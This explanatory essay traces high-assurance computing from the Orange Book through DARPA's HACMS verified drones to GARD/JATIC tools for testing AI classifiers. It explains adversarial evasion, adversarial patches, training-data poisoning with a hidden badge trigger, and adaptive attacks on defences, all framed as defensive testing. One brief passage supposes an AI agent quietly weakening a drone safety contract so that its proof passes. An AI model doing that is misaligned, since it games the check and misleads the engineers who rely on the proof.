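Vendors who had helped with the drafts expected few surprises. IBM had reason to expect a C2 rating for its RACF security software, because a 1982 draft had named it as an example of that class, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it C1. People at the time attributed this to RACF's failure to ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that the check would slow the system too much, but a competing product included it and got a C2.

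The final Orange Book left out the draft's examples, so evaluators had to interpret its wording. Many had not taken part in the discussions that produced it, and questions such as what counted as a "named object" led to long disputes. The centre set up an online forum for evaluators, which collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", which gave vendors little to plan a product around.

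The evaluators also began to insist on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products. They argued, reasonably, that they could not judge a system they didn't understand. Vendors often had no up-to-date design documents, so they hired people to write them. Lipner says these documents served to satisfy the evaluators and did not guide the programmers.

The centre had expected vendors to start at C2 and move up to higher classes. It finished only 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990, and just three were at B2 or above: Honeywell's SCOMP communications computer, Multics and a secure local network. A policy issued in 1987 required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations did increase, but late, with 10 completed in 1991 and 1992 and another 46 over the next six years. Sixty of the 76 evaluations were at C2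 or B1.

### The secure VAX that DEC never sold

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) made one of the most serious commercial attempts at A1. Its VAX security kernel was meant to run several ordinary operating systems on one VAX computer and control what passed between them. DEC conceived the project in 1981, judged it feasible in 1982 and had a research prototype running by 1984.

To guard against sabotage, the developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory that only the kernel group could enter, and they didn't connect it to DEC's own network. The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with 1,000 instructions in the Air Force's demonstration. Nobody completed the kernel's formal specification, which would have been more than 12,000 lines long. The team admitted that it had never integrated the proof work with the programming as well as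 it wanted.

Full external field testing began in late 1989 and went well, and the developers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990. Steven Lipner, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book cited above, was the manager responsible, so his account is first-hand but also defends his own decision. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was better business than selling an unprofitable product. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

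DEC had designed the product for hardware that was now slow and expensive beside its newest machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting office computers, and potential customers complained. Many people had also moved from shared machines to their own workstations. American export controls would probably have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. DEC had plans to deal with the technical problems, but Lipner's group could not convince itself that sales would ever cover the cost of the extra work.

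Honeywell finished SCOMP, which received the first A1 rating in 1985. The proof tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so the engineers did much tedious analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original machines and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell gave up further formal work and aimed for B3.

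Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Schell joined Gemini Computers after leaving the NSA, and the company's GEMSOS kernel was the basis of a network processor that received an A1 rating in 1994. Public money explains part of the contrast with DEC. ARPA had funded SCOMP's development, and Blacker was designed for a Defense Department network, while DEC had to recover its costs from sales.

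Good cost records are rare, but they exist for Honeywell's LOCK project, which also aimed at A1. Over seven years, LOCK became the Standard Mail Guard, a product that controls messages between networks with different classifications. According to its developers' time records for 1987 to 1992, A1's formal assurance work added about 58% to the development cost of the security-critical software. Peters's 1967 estimate of 10% covered a different comparison but still looks very optimistic.

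### Why the high-assurance market stayed small

Slow evaluation clearly did some damage. Buyers who waited five years for a rating got old technology, and most products lacked a committed customer like Blacker's. DEC's experience suggests that faster evaluation would not have been enough. Its kernel took eight years from idea to full field test and was out of date by then. Some of that delay came from the work A1 required of developers, which no change in the evaluation office would have removed.

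Another explanation is that the Orange Book tied features to evidence. A bank that wanted strong evidence that a simple system was secure could not get a high rating without also adopting the military's labels and mandatory controls. Banks had no system of clearances, and they worried less about someone reading an account than about someone altering it. The bundling was deliberate, so that a programme manager could ask for a B2 system without knowing what went into one. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post for the book's thirtieth anniversary, counts this as a strength and calls the preset packages well thought out, but adds that they suited few other purposes.

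But bundling can't explain everything. If it had been the main obstacle, civilian buyers should have been asking for simple products with strong evidence. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that these buyers wanted the features of the C classes and were not much concerned about their low assurance. The buyers didn't think they faced the same kind of attacker as the military.

Weak purchasing rules seem to deserve more of the blame. Agencies would publish requests for bids that implied strong security requirements and then waive or weaken them. Each waiver made sense to the agency, because the less secure product was cheaper and more modern. Together, the waivers kept sales of secure systems low, which raised their price and gave the next agency more reason to ask for a waiver.

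The C2 policy is the closest thing to a test of whether a firmer rule would have helped. Ratings increased after it, but Lipner says it worked largely by default. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so agencies could hardly avoid buying an evaluated system. An A1 requirement would have been much harder to enforce, because agencies would have had to give up the products everyone else used. The Air Force could require fault trees for Minuteman because it was the missile's only customer, but it lacked that leverage over computer companies, which sold most of their machines elsewhere.

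The Naval Research Laboratory found that a message system built on the Bell–LaPadula rules was almost unusable for people who had to handle mail at several classification levels. Such systems could do the work only if some programs were exempt from the rules, and each exemption weakened the mathematical case for trusting the system. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* adds that multilevel systems rarely gave their most demanding military customers as much security as they wanted.

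The Orange Book's main assumption was also going out of date. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers. During the 1990s agencies connected their machines to networks, and *NetTop 8 Years Later* describes how even the national security community could not resist cheap workstations running Windows. Strict purchasing rules would have sold more A1 systems in the 1980s, but it is much less likely that the rules would have survived the move to networks and Windows workstations.

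### What the lower classes achieved

Defenders of the Orange Book can point out that most major vendors sought C2 ratings for their operating systems, and that individual logins, file access controls and security logs are now standard in commercial products. The book also made vendors take notice of security and gave them a common vocabulary. *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (Bell, 2005) argues that the model and the engineering projects around it identified security principles that endure.

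It is harder to know how much of the improvement the Orange Book caused. IBM's reluctance to clear leftover data suggests that some vendors would not have added every C2 feature unprompted. But IBM's competitor already had that feature when the first ratings came out. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have made the same changes anyway. He thinks the scheme did more harm than good because it drew researchers into mandatory controls and formal models that few customers used, and vendors into excessive paperwork.

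A C2 rating could also depend on conditions that few customers would accept. Windows NT had one in 1996, but only for a machine with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing security holes in commercial software, and evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. This is the most damaging evidence against the lower classes. Those classes had encouraged vendors to add security features, but even when a feature works as described, an attacker can get in through a programming mistake elsewhere.

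### The Common Criteria

The NSA's centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. Several European governments agreed on a shared set of criteria, and a company that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe had to pay for evaluation twice. Negotiations in the 1990s led to the Common Criteria, an international scheme that replaced both the Orange Book and the European criteria in 1999. By 2014, 17 countries were carrying out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

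The Common Criteria largely followed the European practice of separating features from evidence. A protection profile sets out the security needs of a type of product, such as a firewall. A separate scale of assurance levels, from 1 to 7, determines how thoroughly evaluators examine the product. A buyer can therefore ask for a simple device with very strong evidence, which the Orange Book had made difficult. Vendors now usually hire a licensed commercial laboratory to examine the product, and a government body certifies the result. This eased the shortage of government evaluators but gave laboratories a reason not to be stricter than their competitors.

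Separating the two did not create a large market for high assurance. In 2008 an operating system reached EAL 6+, a level that has much in common with A1. But when Lipner looked at what was on sale in 2014, the only high-assurance system he found from the Orange Book years was an updated SCOMP. This is further evidence that bundling was not the main obstacle.

The old disputes over documents and interpretations continued under the new scheme. By 2005 some member countries were questioning its value, and the members eventually decided that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit. They turned to narrow lists of security features, with specified tests for each. In 2014 the American branch announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features. Such a test can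 confirm that a computer locks an account after five wrong passwords, but it can't rule out other ways to break in.

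## HACMS and the use of mathematical proof in military vehicles

A mathematical proof can rule out classes of break-in if its assumptions hold. Between August 2012 and April 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used proofs to protect drones, a helicopter and army trucks, and paid professional hackers to attack them. The Orange Book's A1 class had required proof only of a system's design, but HACMS started from an operating system core whose developers had also proved the code.

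Vehicles needed this protection because software had come to control their brakes, steering and engines. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers took over a car in 2011 without touching it. One of their methods was a song on a CD, which played normally on a PC but exploited a flaw in the car's CD player. In 2015 two hackers disabled a Jeep's transmission while a reporter was driving it on a highway, which led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

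All three authors managed HACMS at DARPA. They write that two existing pieces of verified software, the Australian microkernel seL4 and the French compiler CompCert, gave the agency confidence that the programme could work. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and a compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Proof tools had also become much faster. In a trial on one standard type of logic problem, the best program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, while the best from 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine.

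### The vehicles and the rules of attack

HACMS assumed that an attacker knew everything about a vehicle, including its design and source code, but had no physical access to it. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can hit many vehicles at once over a wide area, and physical attacks on that scale take far more resources. To keep the programme manageable, DARPA also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

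Each team had an open vehicle that every researcher could study and change, and a proprietary or restricted one that only researchers with ties to the organisation behind it could access. The Air Team used a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Researchers tried out their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. The Ground Team worked on a small robot and an army heavy transporter. According to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the Air Team's project cost $18 million over four and a half years.

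The programme had three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the researchers gave their vehicles to a red team, which checked that the vehicles still did their job and then tried to hack into them. The first check ensured that the researchers had not secured a vehicle by removing something it needed, such as a drone's radio.

### How the parts worked together

The helicopter had two computers, and so did the quadcopter from the second phase on. The flight computer kept the vehicle stable and controlled the motors. The mission computer talked to the ground station and ran extras such as the camera. The designers wanted to prevent an attacker who broke into the camera software from taking control of the flight.

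The seL4 microkernel divides the software into components and controls what passes between them. A component can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and what the holder may do with it. The camera software holds no capability for the channel to the flight computer, so it cannot send anything there. The developers proved that the kernel's C code matches its specification. They also proved that, in a suitably configured system, no component can gain more access than the security policy allows, or change or learn about another component's data without permission. The security kernels of the Orange Book era had military clearance levels built in, but seL4 lets the system's designers choose the policy.

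Some components can't be isolated from attackers because their job is to read messages from outside. Many break-ins exploit memory errors in such code. Suppose a program reserves space for 16 characters and an attacker sends 60. In C, the other 44 may overwrite neighbouring data, including the address of the next instruction, and the attacker can then choose what the computer does next. Galois, an American software company, created a restricted language called Ivory that excludes such errors, and a translator that turns Ivory programs into memory-safe C. Programmers have less freedom in Ivory than in C, and they can still write a memory-safe program that does the wrong thing.

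The Air Team also needed to know whether the components would work properly together. Engineers described the vehicle's components and connections in a modelling language called AADL. A tool called AGREE, from Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, let them give each component a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. For three components in a row, with assumptions A and guarantees G, the tool has to establish that:

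The conditions assumed for the whole system imply A₁.

G₁ implies A₂, and G₂ implies A₃.

G₁, G₂ and G₃ together imply the requirement on the whole system.

Suppose a stop command must reach the motors within 100 milliseconds. The radio is guaranteed to pass it on within 20, the decryption component within 30 and the flight computer within 40. The total is 90, so the design meets the requirement. If an engineer proposes a stronger cipher that takes 50 milliseconds, the total rises to 110 and AGREE reports a violation before anyone builds it. AGREE checks only the model, so engineers need separate evidence that the real decryption code finishes in time. But they can gather that evidence one component at a time, because seL4 prevents components from affecting each other through channels that the model leaves out.

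Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in proof, did most of the work on the helicopter, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. The engineers first moved the existing mission software, together with its Linux operating system, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it let them split the software into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the communications, cryptography and mission management software as separate components that ran directly on seL4, and left the camera and WiFi software in Linux. Klein and colleagues call this a "seismic security retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes.

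### The red-team tests

Before the researchers changed anything, the red team had six weeks of unrestricted access to the vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The team connected to the quadcopter in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They also got into the helicopter's flight computer and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*.

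For the first phase, the Air Team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. The new version could hold its height and direction, but it had only about 80% of the original's satellite navigation. It did not yet use seL4. The researchers had proved that it was memory-safe, that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that it would eventually act on any valid message that reached it. The red team again had six weeks, with all the source code and design documents but no physical access, and could not break in.

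The second phase covered both the quadcopter and the Little Bird, now with seL4 on their mission computers. In six weeks the red team failed to get into either vehicle remotely. DARPA then gave the attackers root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition. They could run any code they liked there, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was in the air and wrecked the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

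In February 2017, at the end of the third phase, the attackers tried the same on the Little Bird in flight, with at least one pilot on board. They had root access to the camera's virtual machine and all the code and documents. They attacked through rogue camera software and through an infected USB stick that, in the test scenario, a maintenance worker had plugged in. They took over some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely. By then it also had a geofence, software that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and the team had proved that the geofence worked correctly. Klein and colleagues describe one safety pilot who never touched the controls, whereas DARPA describes two test pilots at the controls.

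DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker convention in 2021 and challenged people there to steal it. Nobody managed to.

A failed attack is usually weak evidence of security, as earlier sections explained, but these failures are stronger evidence because the red team had already beaten the original vehicles with similar access. The tests cannot establish how much the proofs contributed, however. Between the first test and the last, the quadcopter gained message authentication, a new operating system, memory-safe code and separate partitions, and DARPA did not test a version with all of these but no proofs. An ordinary microkernel with the same partitions might have stopped the same attackers. The best reason to think that the proofs helped comes from Heiser (2026), who points in *seL4* to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial operating systems built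 on microkernels without such proofs. Heiser helped create seL4, so he is not a neutral source, but the vulnerabilities are on public record.

### What the proofs cost

The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and Fisher and colleagues put its proof at about 480,000 lines, or 48 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. Proving it correct took another 11, and the team spent nine more improving its proof tools. Heiser gives a smaller figure for the first proof, 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, so the 480,000 figure probably includes later security proofs. The proofs now total well over a million lines.

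At 220 working days a year, seL4's 10,000 lines in 11 person-years come to about four lines per person per day. Specialists in the Orange Book era managed two to six. The comparison is rough, because the projects proved different things and seL4's figure leaves out the work on tools. Still, it suggests that proving a line of code did not take far less work than before. HACMS was practical because the kernel was small and the teams could use the same proof on a drone, a helicopter and a truck.

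Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with a specification twice as long would take about four times the work. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Even if effort grew only in proportion to the amount of code, verifying ten million lines at seL4's rate would take 11,000 person-years. That is why the Air Team put Linux in a partition instead of trying to verify it.

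The verified software was only slightly slower. On the standard test for microkernels, seL4 took 227 processor cycles to send a message, about 10% more than the 206 taken by a similar kernel without a proof. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no change in how the helicopter handled.

CompCert took much less work to verify than the seL4 microkernel. Its code and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. (*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, a later survey by Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), lists six person-years for CompCert and 31.2 for seL4.) Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A correct compiler is easy to describe, since the translated program must behave like the original, but a correct microkernel has no short description. A compiler also works in separate stages that can each have their own proof, whereas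 the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled at the second optimisation level of GCC, a widely used free compiler.

### What the proofs leave out

DARPA sometimes overstates these results. It writes that proving software does what it should, and nothing else, "implies someone cannot hack it". Fisher and colleagues are more careful. They deal only with implementation mistakes and point out that a system can also fail through weak passwords, bad configuration or misuse.

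The assumption about hardware is a large one. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that the contents of neighbouring cells change, and no proof about seL4's code can prevent that. The proofs also do not stop a program from working out a secret by timing how long another program takes. As of March 2026, they applied only when the kernel ran on a single processor core, although most modern chips have several. The version of seL4 that can limit each task's processor time was still unverified. On the quadcopter, the proof about valid messages covered only those that arrived, so an enemy could still jam the radio.

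Much of the vehicles' software had no proof. The camera ran on standard Linux, which the designers expected to have weaknesses, and the helicopter's network component was ordinary C. Ivory, the language used for some other parts, guaranteed memory safety and protection against crashes, but not correct behaviour. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole vehicle remained informal.

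The CompCert compiler shows what such limits mean in practice. Researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in places its proof didn't cover, namely an unproved part of the compiler and its model of the hardware. The researchers then used six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code, without success. Every other compiler they tested had such errors.

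The unmanned supply truck's image classifier would run where the camera software ran on the Little Bird. With seL4 underneath, someone who hijacked the classifier could not take over the brakes, but could still make the classifier report an empty road. The Little Bird's mission manager checked the data it received from the camera, but the truck's controller has no simple way to check whether a person is really there. A geofence check is much easier to specify and prove correct, because it only compares a position with a boundary.

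### From military contracts to civilian products

Fisher and colleagues hoped to start a "virtuous cycle" in which military agencies would require proofs of correctness in new contracts, and companies would develop the skills and tools to win those contracts. The companies could then use the same skills to make safer civilian products, such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. Fault trees had spread similarly when Boeing took them from the Minuteman contract to its airliners.

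In 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as the most influential of its programmes from ten years earlier. But the first step of the cycle has mostly not happened, so the theory remains largely untried. A panel description in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) states that certification schemes and public policy still resist any meaningful requirement for proof. It describes a deadlock in which nobody invests in the technology without a market, no market develops without a mandate, and the authorities won't mandate immature technology.

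Some civilian companies have adopted seL4 anyway. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in electric cars since the launch of the ONVO L60 in 2024. MEP uses it in a voice system that air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*. Kry10 sells an seL4-based operating system for connected devices, and ABB has evaluated seL4 for equipment that protects power and transport networks. The foundation's examples do not include insulin pumps or pacemakers, though it notes that many uses are not public. By comparison, QNX, the best-known rival without such proofs, is in more than 275 million cars, according to an abstract for the 2026 summit.

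Government customers have also used seL4. Heiser reports that it runs in national security systems. Trustworthy Systems' *Real-world engagement* describes a device, developed with Australia's defence science agency, that shows information from networks with different security classifications on one screen without letting it leak between them. The Military Airlift Command had wanted something similar in the 1960s.

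The skills behind these products seem to have spread mainly through people. Heiser writes that most successful uses of seL4 came from close work with its creators or from companies that hired several graduates of the University of New South Wales, where he teaches. Andronick (2019), in *Successes in Deployed Verified Software*, gives much of the credit to seL4's open-source release, which let companies experiment before committing to a redesign. She also mentions DARPA's grants to small businesses. HACMS helped by paying for improvements and showing that the kernel worked in a real aircraft, but none of this required a military buyer to insist on proof.

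Civilian buyers have sometimes paid for verification without a military example to follow. Huang and colleagues list the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which took 250 person-years, and software for British air traffic control, which took more than 50. Unlike companies that make consumer gadgets, operators of such systems answer to safety regulators and can spread the cost over decades of use.

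A shortage of experts is one reason other companies hold back. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 specialists in formal methods, and Heiser still thinks the shortage slows seL4's adoption. The kernel comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, so its users have to add them, and doing that well takes years of practice. Newer systems built on seL4 should help. A second-year student wrote the Ethernet driver for one of them, LionsOS, in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775.

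Cofer's (2024) slides for that year's seL4 summit, *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, include an assessment that defence contractors badly need formal methods but have limited resources, trouble recruiting and tools that break easily. Big technology companies have more skilled staff and control their own development processes. Facebook, for example, built a tool called Infer that checks each change to its apps in under ten minutes. Infer proves only that two common kinds of error are absent, but a company that changes its software thousands of times a day gains more from this than from a complete proof that takes years.

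Cost and delay will probably keep full proofs out of most products. Fisher and colleagues expect them to remain too expensive in sectors such as online entertainment unless regulation, liability or insurance requires them. Andronick recounts that fear of lawsuits did not push companies towards verified software, although the computer scientist Tony Hoare had once expected it to. A company could always defend itself against a claim of negligence by pointing out that it had followed normal practice, which rarely includes verification.

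Defenders of seL4 argue that proving software correct takes less effort than it appears to. Heiser says that seL4's proof took no more effort than traditional methods of building high-assurance software, which offer no guarantees. This is a strong argument for a company that already has to meet aviation or nuclear standards, but a weak one for a company that would otherwise use ordinary software with ordinary testing.

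A military mandate might break the deadlock, but it could also fail as the Orange Book's purchasing rules did. If the Pentagon demanded proofs before its contractors had people who could produce them, programme managers would probably choose waivers over long delays. A modest requirement would be easier to enforce. For example, a contract could require a verified kernel and proofs of the few components that control a vehicle's movement, which is roughly what Boeing delivered.

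The clearest recent progress towards a requirement has come from European civilian law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security rules for products with software. Companies that follow its official technical standards are presumed to comply. Early drafts of the standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to run extra checks for memory errors that its proof already ruled out. June Andronick, now at the verification company Proofcraft, proposed three additions that recognise proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters accepted all three, although the standard was not yet final when she reported this. The change makes proofs more useful to companies that already have them, but it does not make proof mandatory, as the DARPA managers had envisaged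 doing.

### Tools for ordinary engineers

DARPA has since concentrated on making proof easier for contractors. It followed HACMS with several related programmes, and in March 2023 it announced PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems). DARPA claimed at the time that formal methods were reaching a "tipping point" and could soon become affordable for developers with no training in them.

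PROVERS aims to reduce the work of repairing proofs as well as writing them. When a programmer changes verified code, the old proof may no longer hold. In 2019, the seL4 team's rule was that nobody could add a change that broke the proof to the verified code until a specialist had repaired the proof. That rule is workable for a research group but not for a contractor who has to fix a drone's software within a week.

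Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads a PROVERS project called INSPECTA with partners that include the creators of seL4. The project builds checks into tools engineers already use. When an engineer submits a change to the architecture model, a server checks the contracts and sends an email if one fails. Kansas State University is connecting those contracts to the source code, which narrows the gap between model and program that HACMS left open. Carnegie Mellon University is working on a tool that lets programmers write specifications alongside their code in Rust, a memory-safe language, and get feedback almost immediately. The University of Kansas is using machine learning to repair broken proofs.

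Like HACMS, INSPECTA has an open vehicle and a restricted one. DornerWorks provides a drone platform that anyone on the project may use, and Collins plans to apply the tools to the mission computer of the Army's Launched Effects, which are small tube-launched drones. If Collins's product engineers can keep the proofs up to date as requirements change, that will be better evidence for DARPA's tipping point than anything HACMS produced, because the inventors of the HACMS tools were always available to help.

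Language models may change the economics of formal verification. At the 2026 summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State described AI agents that draft models, contracts and code for INSPECTA and then run the verification tools. Formal methods suit this kind of work because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the checker doesn't test whether the contract specifies the right property. An agent that cannot prove a drone stays 50 metres from people could weaken the contract to 5 metres, and the checker would accept the proof. Hatcliff's process therefore includes points where people take part in the design, help specify the properties and carry out audits.

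The Capstone programme applies the tools to working military platforms. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* says the projects should also produce a guide to best practice, which other contractors could use as a template. The companion accelerator will fund smaller, 18-month projects. If the projects publish their costs alongside the red-team results, buyers will be able to compare the cost of proof with the weaknesses it removed. HACMS did not make this comparison possible for an ordinary contractor.

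DARPA also wants the Capstone projects to speed up the "authority to operate", the official approval that a military system needs before it enters service. Programme managers have deadlines, and many would pay for proofs that got a system approved months earlier, even if no contract required them.

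## GARD and JATIC build shared tools for testing AI

Proofs like those in HACMS can't show that an image classifier recognises people, so its buyers have to rely heavily on testing. DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office have both paid for shared testing software. Some of it builds on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free library of attacks and defences that IBM started. IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation's AI body, and DARPA paid to extend it under its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. A smaller version, HEART, is now part of the Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC).

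### How an attacker can fool or corrupt a classifier

IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists four kinds of attack. Evasion changes an input so that the model makes a mistake, and poisoning changes the training data so that the attacker can control the model later. Extraction steals a model by sending it many queries, and inference reveals private information about the training data. GARD focused on deception, so evasion and poisoning matter most here.

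Evasion works because a photograph contains so many numbers. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each value in a photograph by a weight, adds up the results and reports a person if the total is above zero. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which here run from 0 to 1. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes each value by 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the total, shifts it by:

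150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

The attacker's noise is nearly 400 times as effective as equally faint random noise, so tests with random camera noise reveal little about attacks.

Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, so attackers work in small steps. In a common method called projected gradient descent, the attacker calculates how a slight change to each value would affect the classifier's error, which mathematicians call the gradient. The attacker then moves every value a little in the direction that increases the error and repeats the calculation:

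new image = clip(image + step × sign(gradient))

The "clip" operation keeps each change within a set limit, so the noise stays faint. This is a white-box attack because the attacker needs to see inside the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model images and look at its answers.

Stickers are more practical for an enemy, who usually can't alter the data inside the supply truck's camera. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described a sticker that might make an algorithm classify a tank as a school bus. Such a sticker, called an adversarial patch, greatly changes a small part of the picture. It has to work from different distances and in different light, which makes it harder to design than faint noise.

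Someone could poison the classifier by slipping 50 photographs of people wearing a certain badge, labelled "empty road", into a training set of 100,000. The classifier might learn to ignore anyone wearing that badge and still recognise everyone else. A buyer who doesn't know about the badge would have no reason to test for it, so the classifier would pass.

### Armory and its practice targets

When GARD began, researchers had already published dozens of attacks and defences. DARPA's *GARD* states that most defences worked only against particular attacks, and that evaluations often used simplistic measures with little relevance to security. The programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and defences against broad categories of attack. It also needed a fair way to compare those defences.

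Armory, a testbed from the company Two Six Technologies, was designed to make tests of defences comparable. A researcher supplies a model with its defence and chooses a scenario, and Armory runs attacks from ART against the model. Other researchers can repeat the test with the same data and attack, or change one of them to see whether the result holds. If two teams used different photographs and different strengths of noise, they could not tell whether the better score came from a better defence or an easier test.

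Suppose an undefended classifier correctly labels 950 of 1,000 normal photographs, but only 20 after an attack. With a defence, it correctly labels 920 normal photographs and 600 attacked ones. That is 30 fewer correct answers in normal use and 580 more under attack, which looks like an excellent trade-off.

The trade may disappear once the attacker knows about the defence. Suppose the defence rounds the pixel values. Tiny changes to the image then usually have no effect on the classifier's answer, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack has no direction to follow. But the attacker can calculate the gradient on a copy without the rounding and use it against the defended model. If that brings the score down from 600 to 40, the defence had mostly protected the classifier against one method of attack.

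*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents this kind of work on thirteen published defences. The researchers read each paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable, studied its source code and developed attacks tailored to it. They argue that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong test adapted to the defence, though they don't dismiss the ideas behind the defences they tested.

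This limits testbeds such as Armory, which can repeat an attack exactly but can't devise one to get round a new defence. DARPA seems to have understood this. DARPA (2021) reported that researchers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, only to find that it failed after minor changes. GARD therefore released a set of "test dummies" from Google Research, deliberately flawed defences based on common ideas. Researchers can practise breaking them before they evaluate their own. The programme also released APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches.

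Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared this openness to cryptography, where codes improve because anyone may try to break them. The comparison is a good argument for publishing the tools, but it gives less reason to trust the defences, because some ciphers have survived decades of public attack and no classifier has a similar record.

Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical attacks. Defences can be the best available and still be weak, and neither his remarks nor DARPA's 2021 announcement included figures for how often these ones worked. The HACMS tests had produced better public evidence.

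### The Pentagon's AI office takes over

The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. Turek said DARPA had given some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. He called the office a natural partner because it could spread a tool across the whole department.

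CDAO was already looking for such tools before GARD's funding ended. CDAO issued a challenge to industry for JATIC's test software in November 2022, according to Intelligence Community News. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides, cites a survey that found widespread interest in shared test infrastructure among military programmes, which were meanwhile paying for their own tools. The slides also report that military testers lacked experience with AI and had few tools for realistic operating conditions. GAO had found that such demand was one of the main reasons DARPA's results came into use.

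Armory is an example of the handover from GARD to JATIC. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* succeeds the GARD version, whose repository the company planned to archive in 2024. The new library's acknowledgements list two contracts, one from DARPA and one from the Army for JATIC. The company could therefore keep developing the software for a new customer without first finding a commercial market.

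ART needed more adaptation because it serves everyone who works on machine learning security, from academics to companies. HEART is a selection of ART's methods for people who test military models. It sorts attacks by whether someone could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make and whether they are white-box or black-box. It also has guides, worked examples and an application for people who write little code. Testers with little time probably need this help more than a larger choice of attacks.

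JATIC covers much more than deliberate attacks. CDAO's slides list eleven tools, including these:

| Tool | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Armory | Two Six Technologies | Runs evaluations of attacks and defences |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Kitware | Simulates realistic changes in images, based on models of the sensor |
| Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) | Kitware | Highlights the parts of an image that influenced a prediction |
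| RealLabel | MORSE Corp | Uses a model's predictions to find possible mistakes in the labels |
| Gradient | MORSE Corp | Turns test results into PowerPoint reports |

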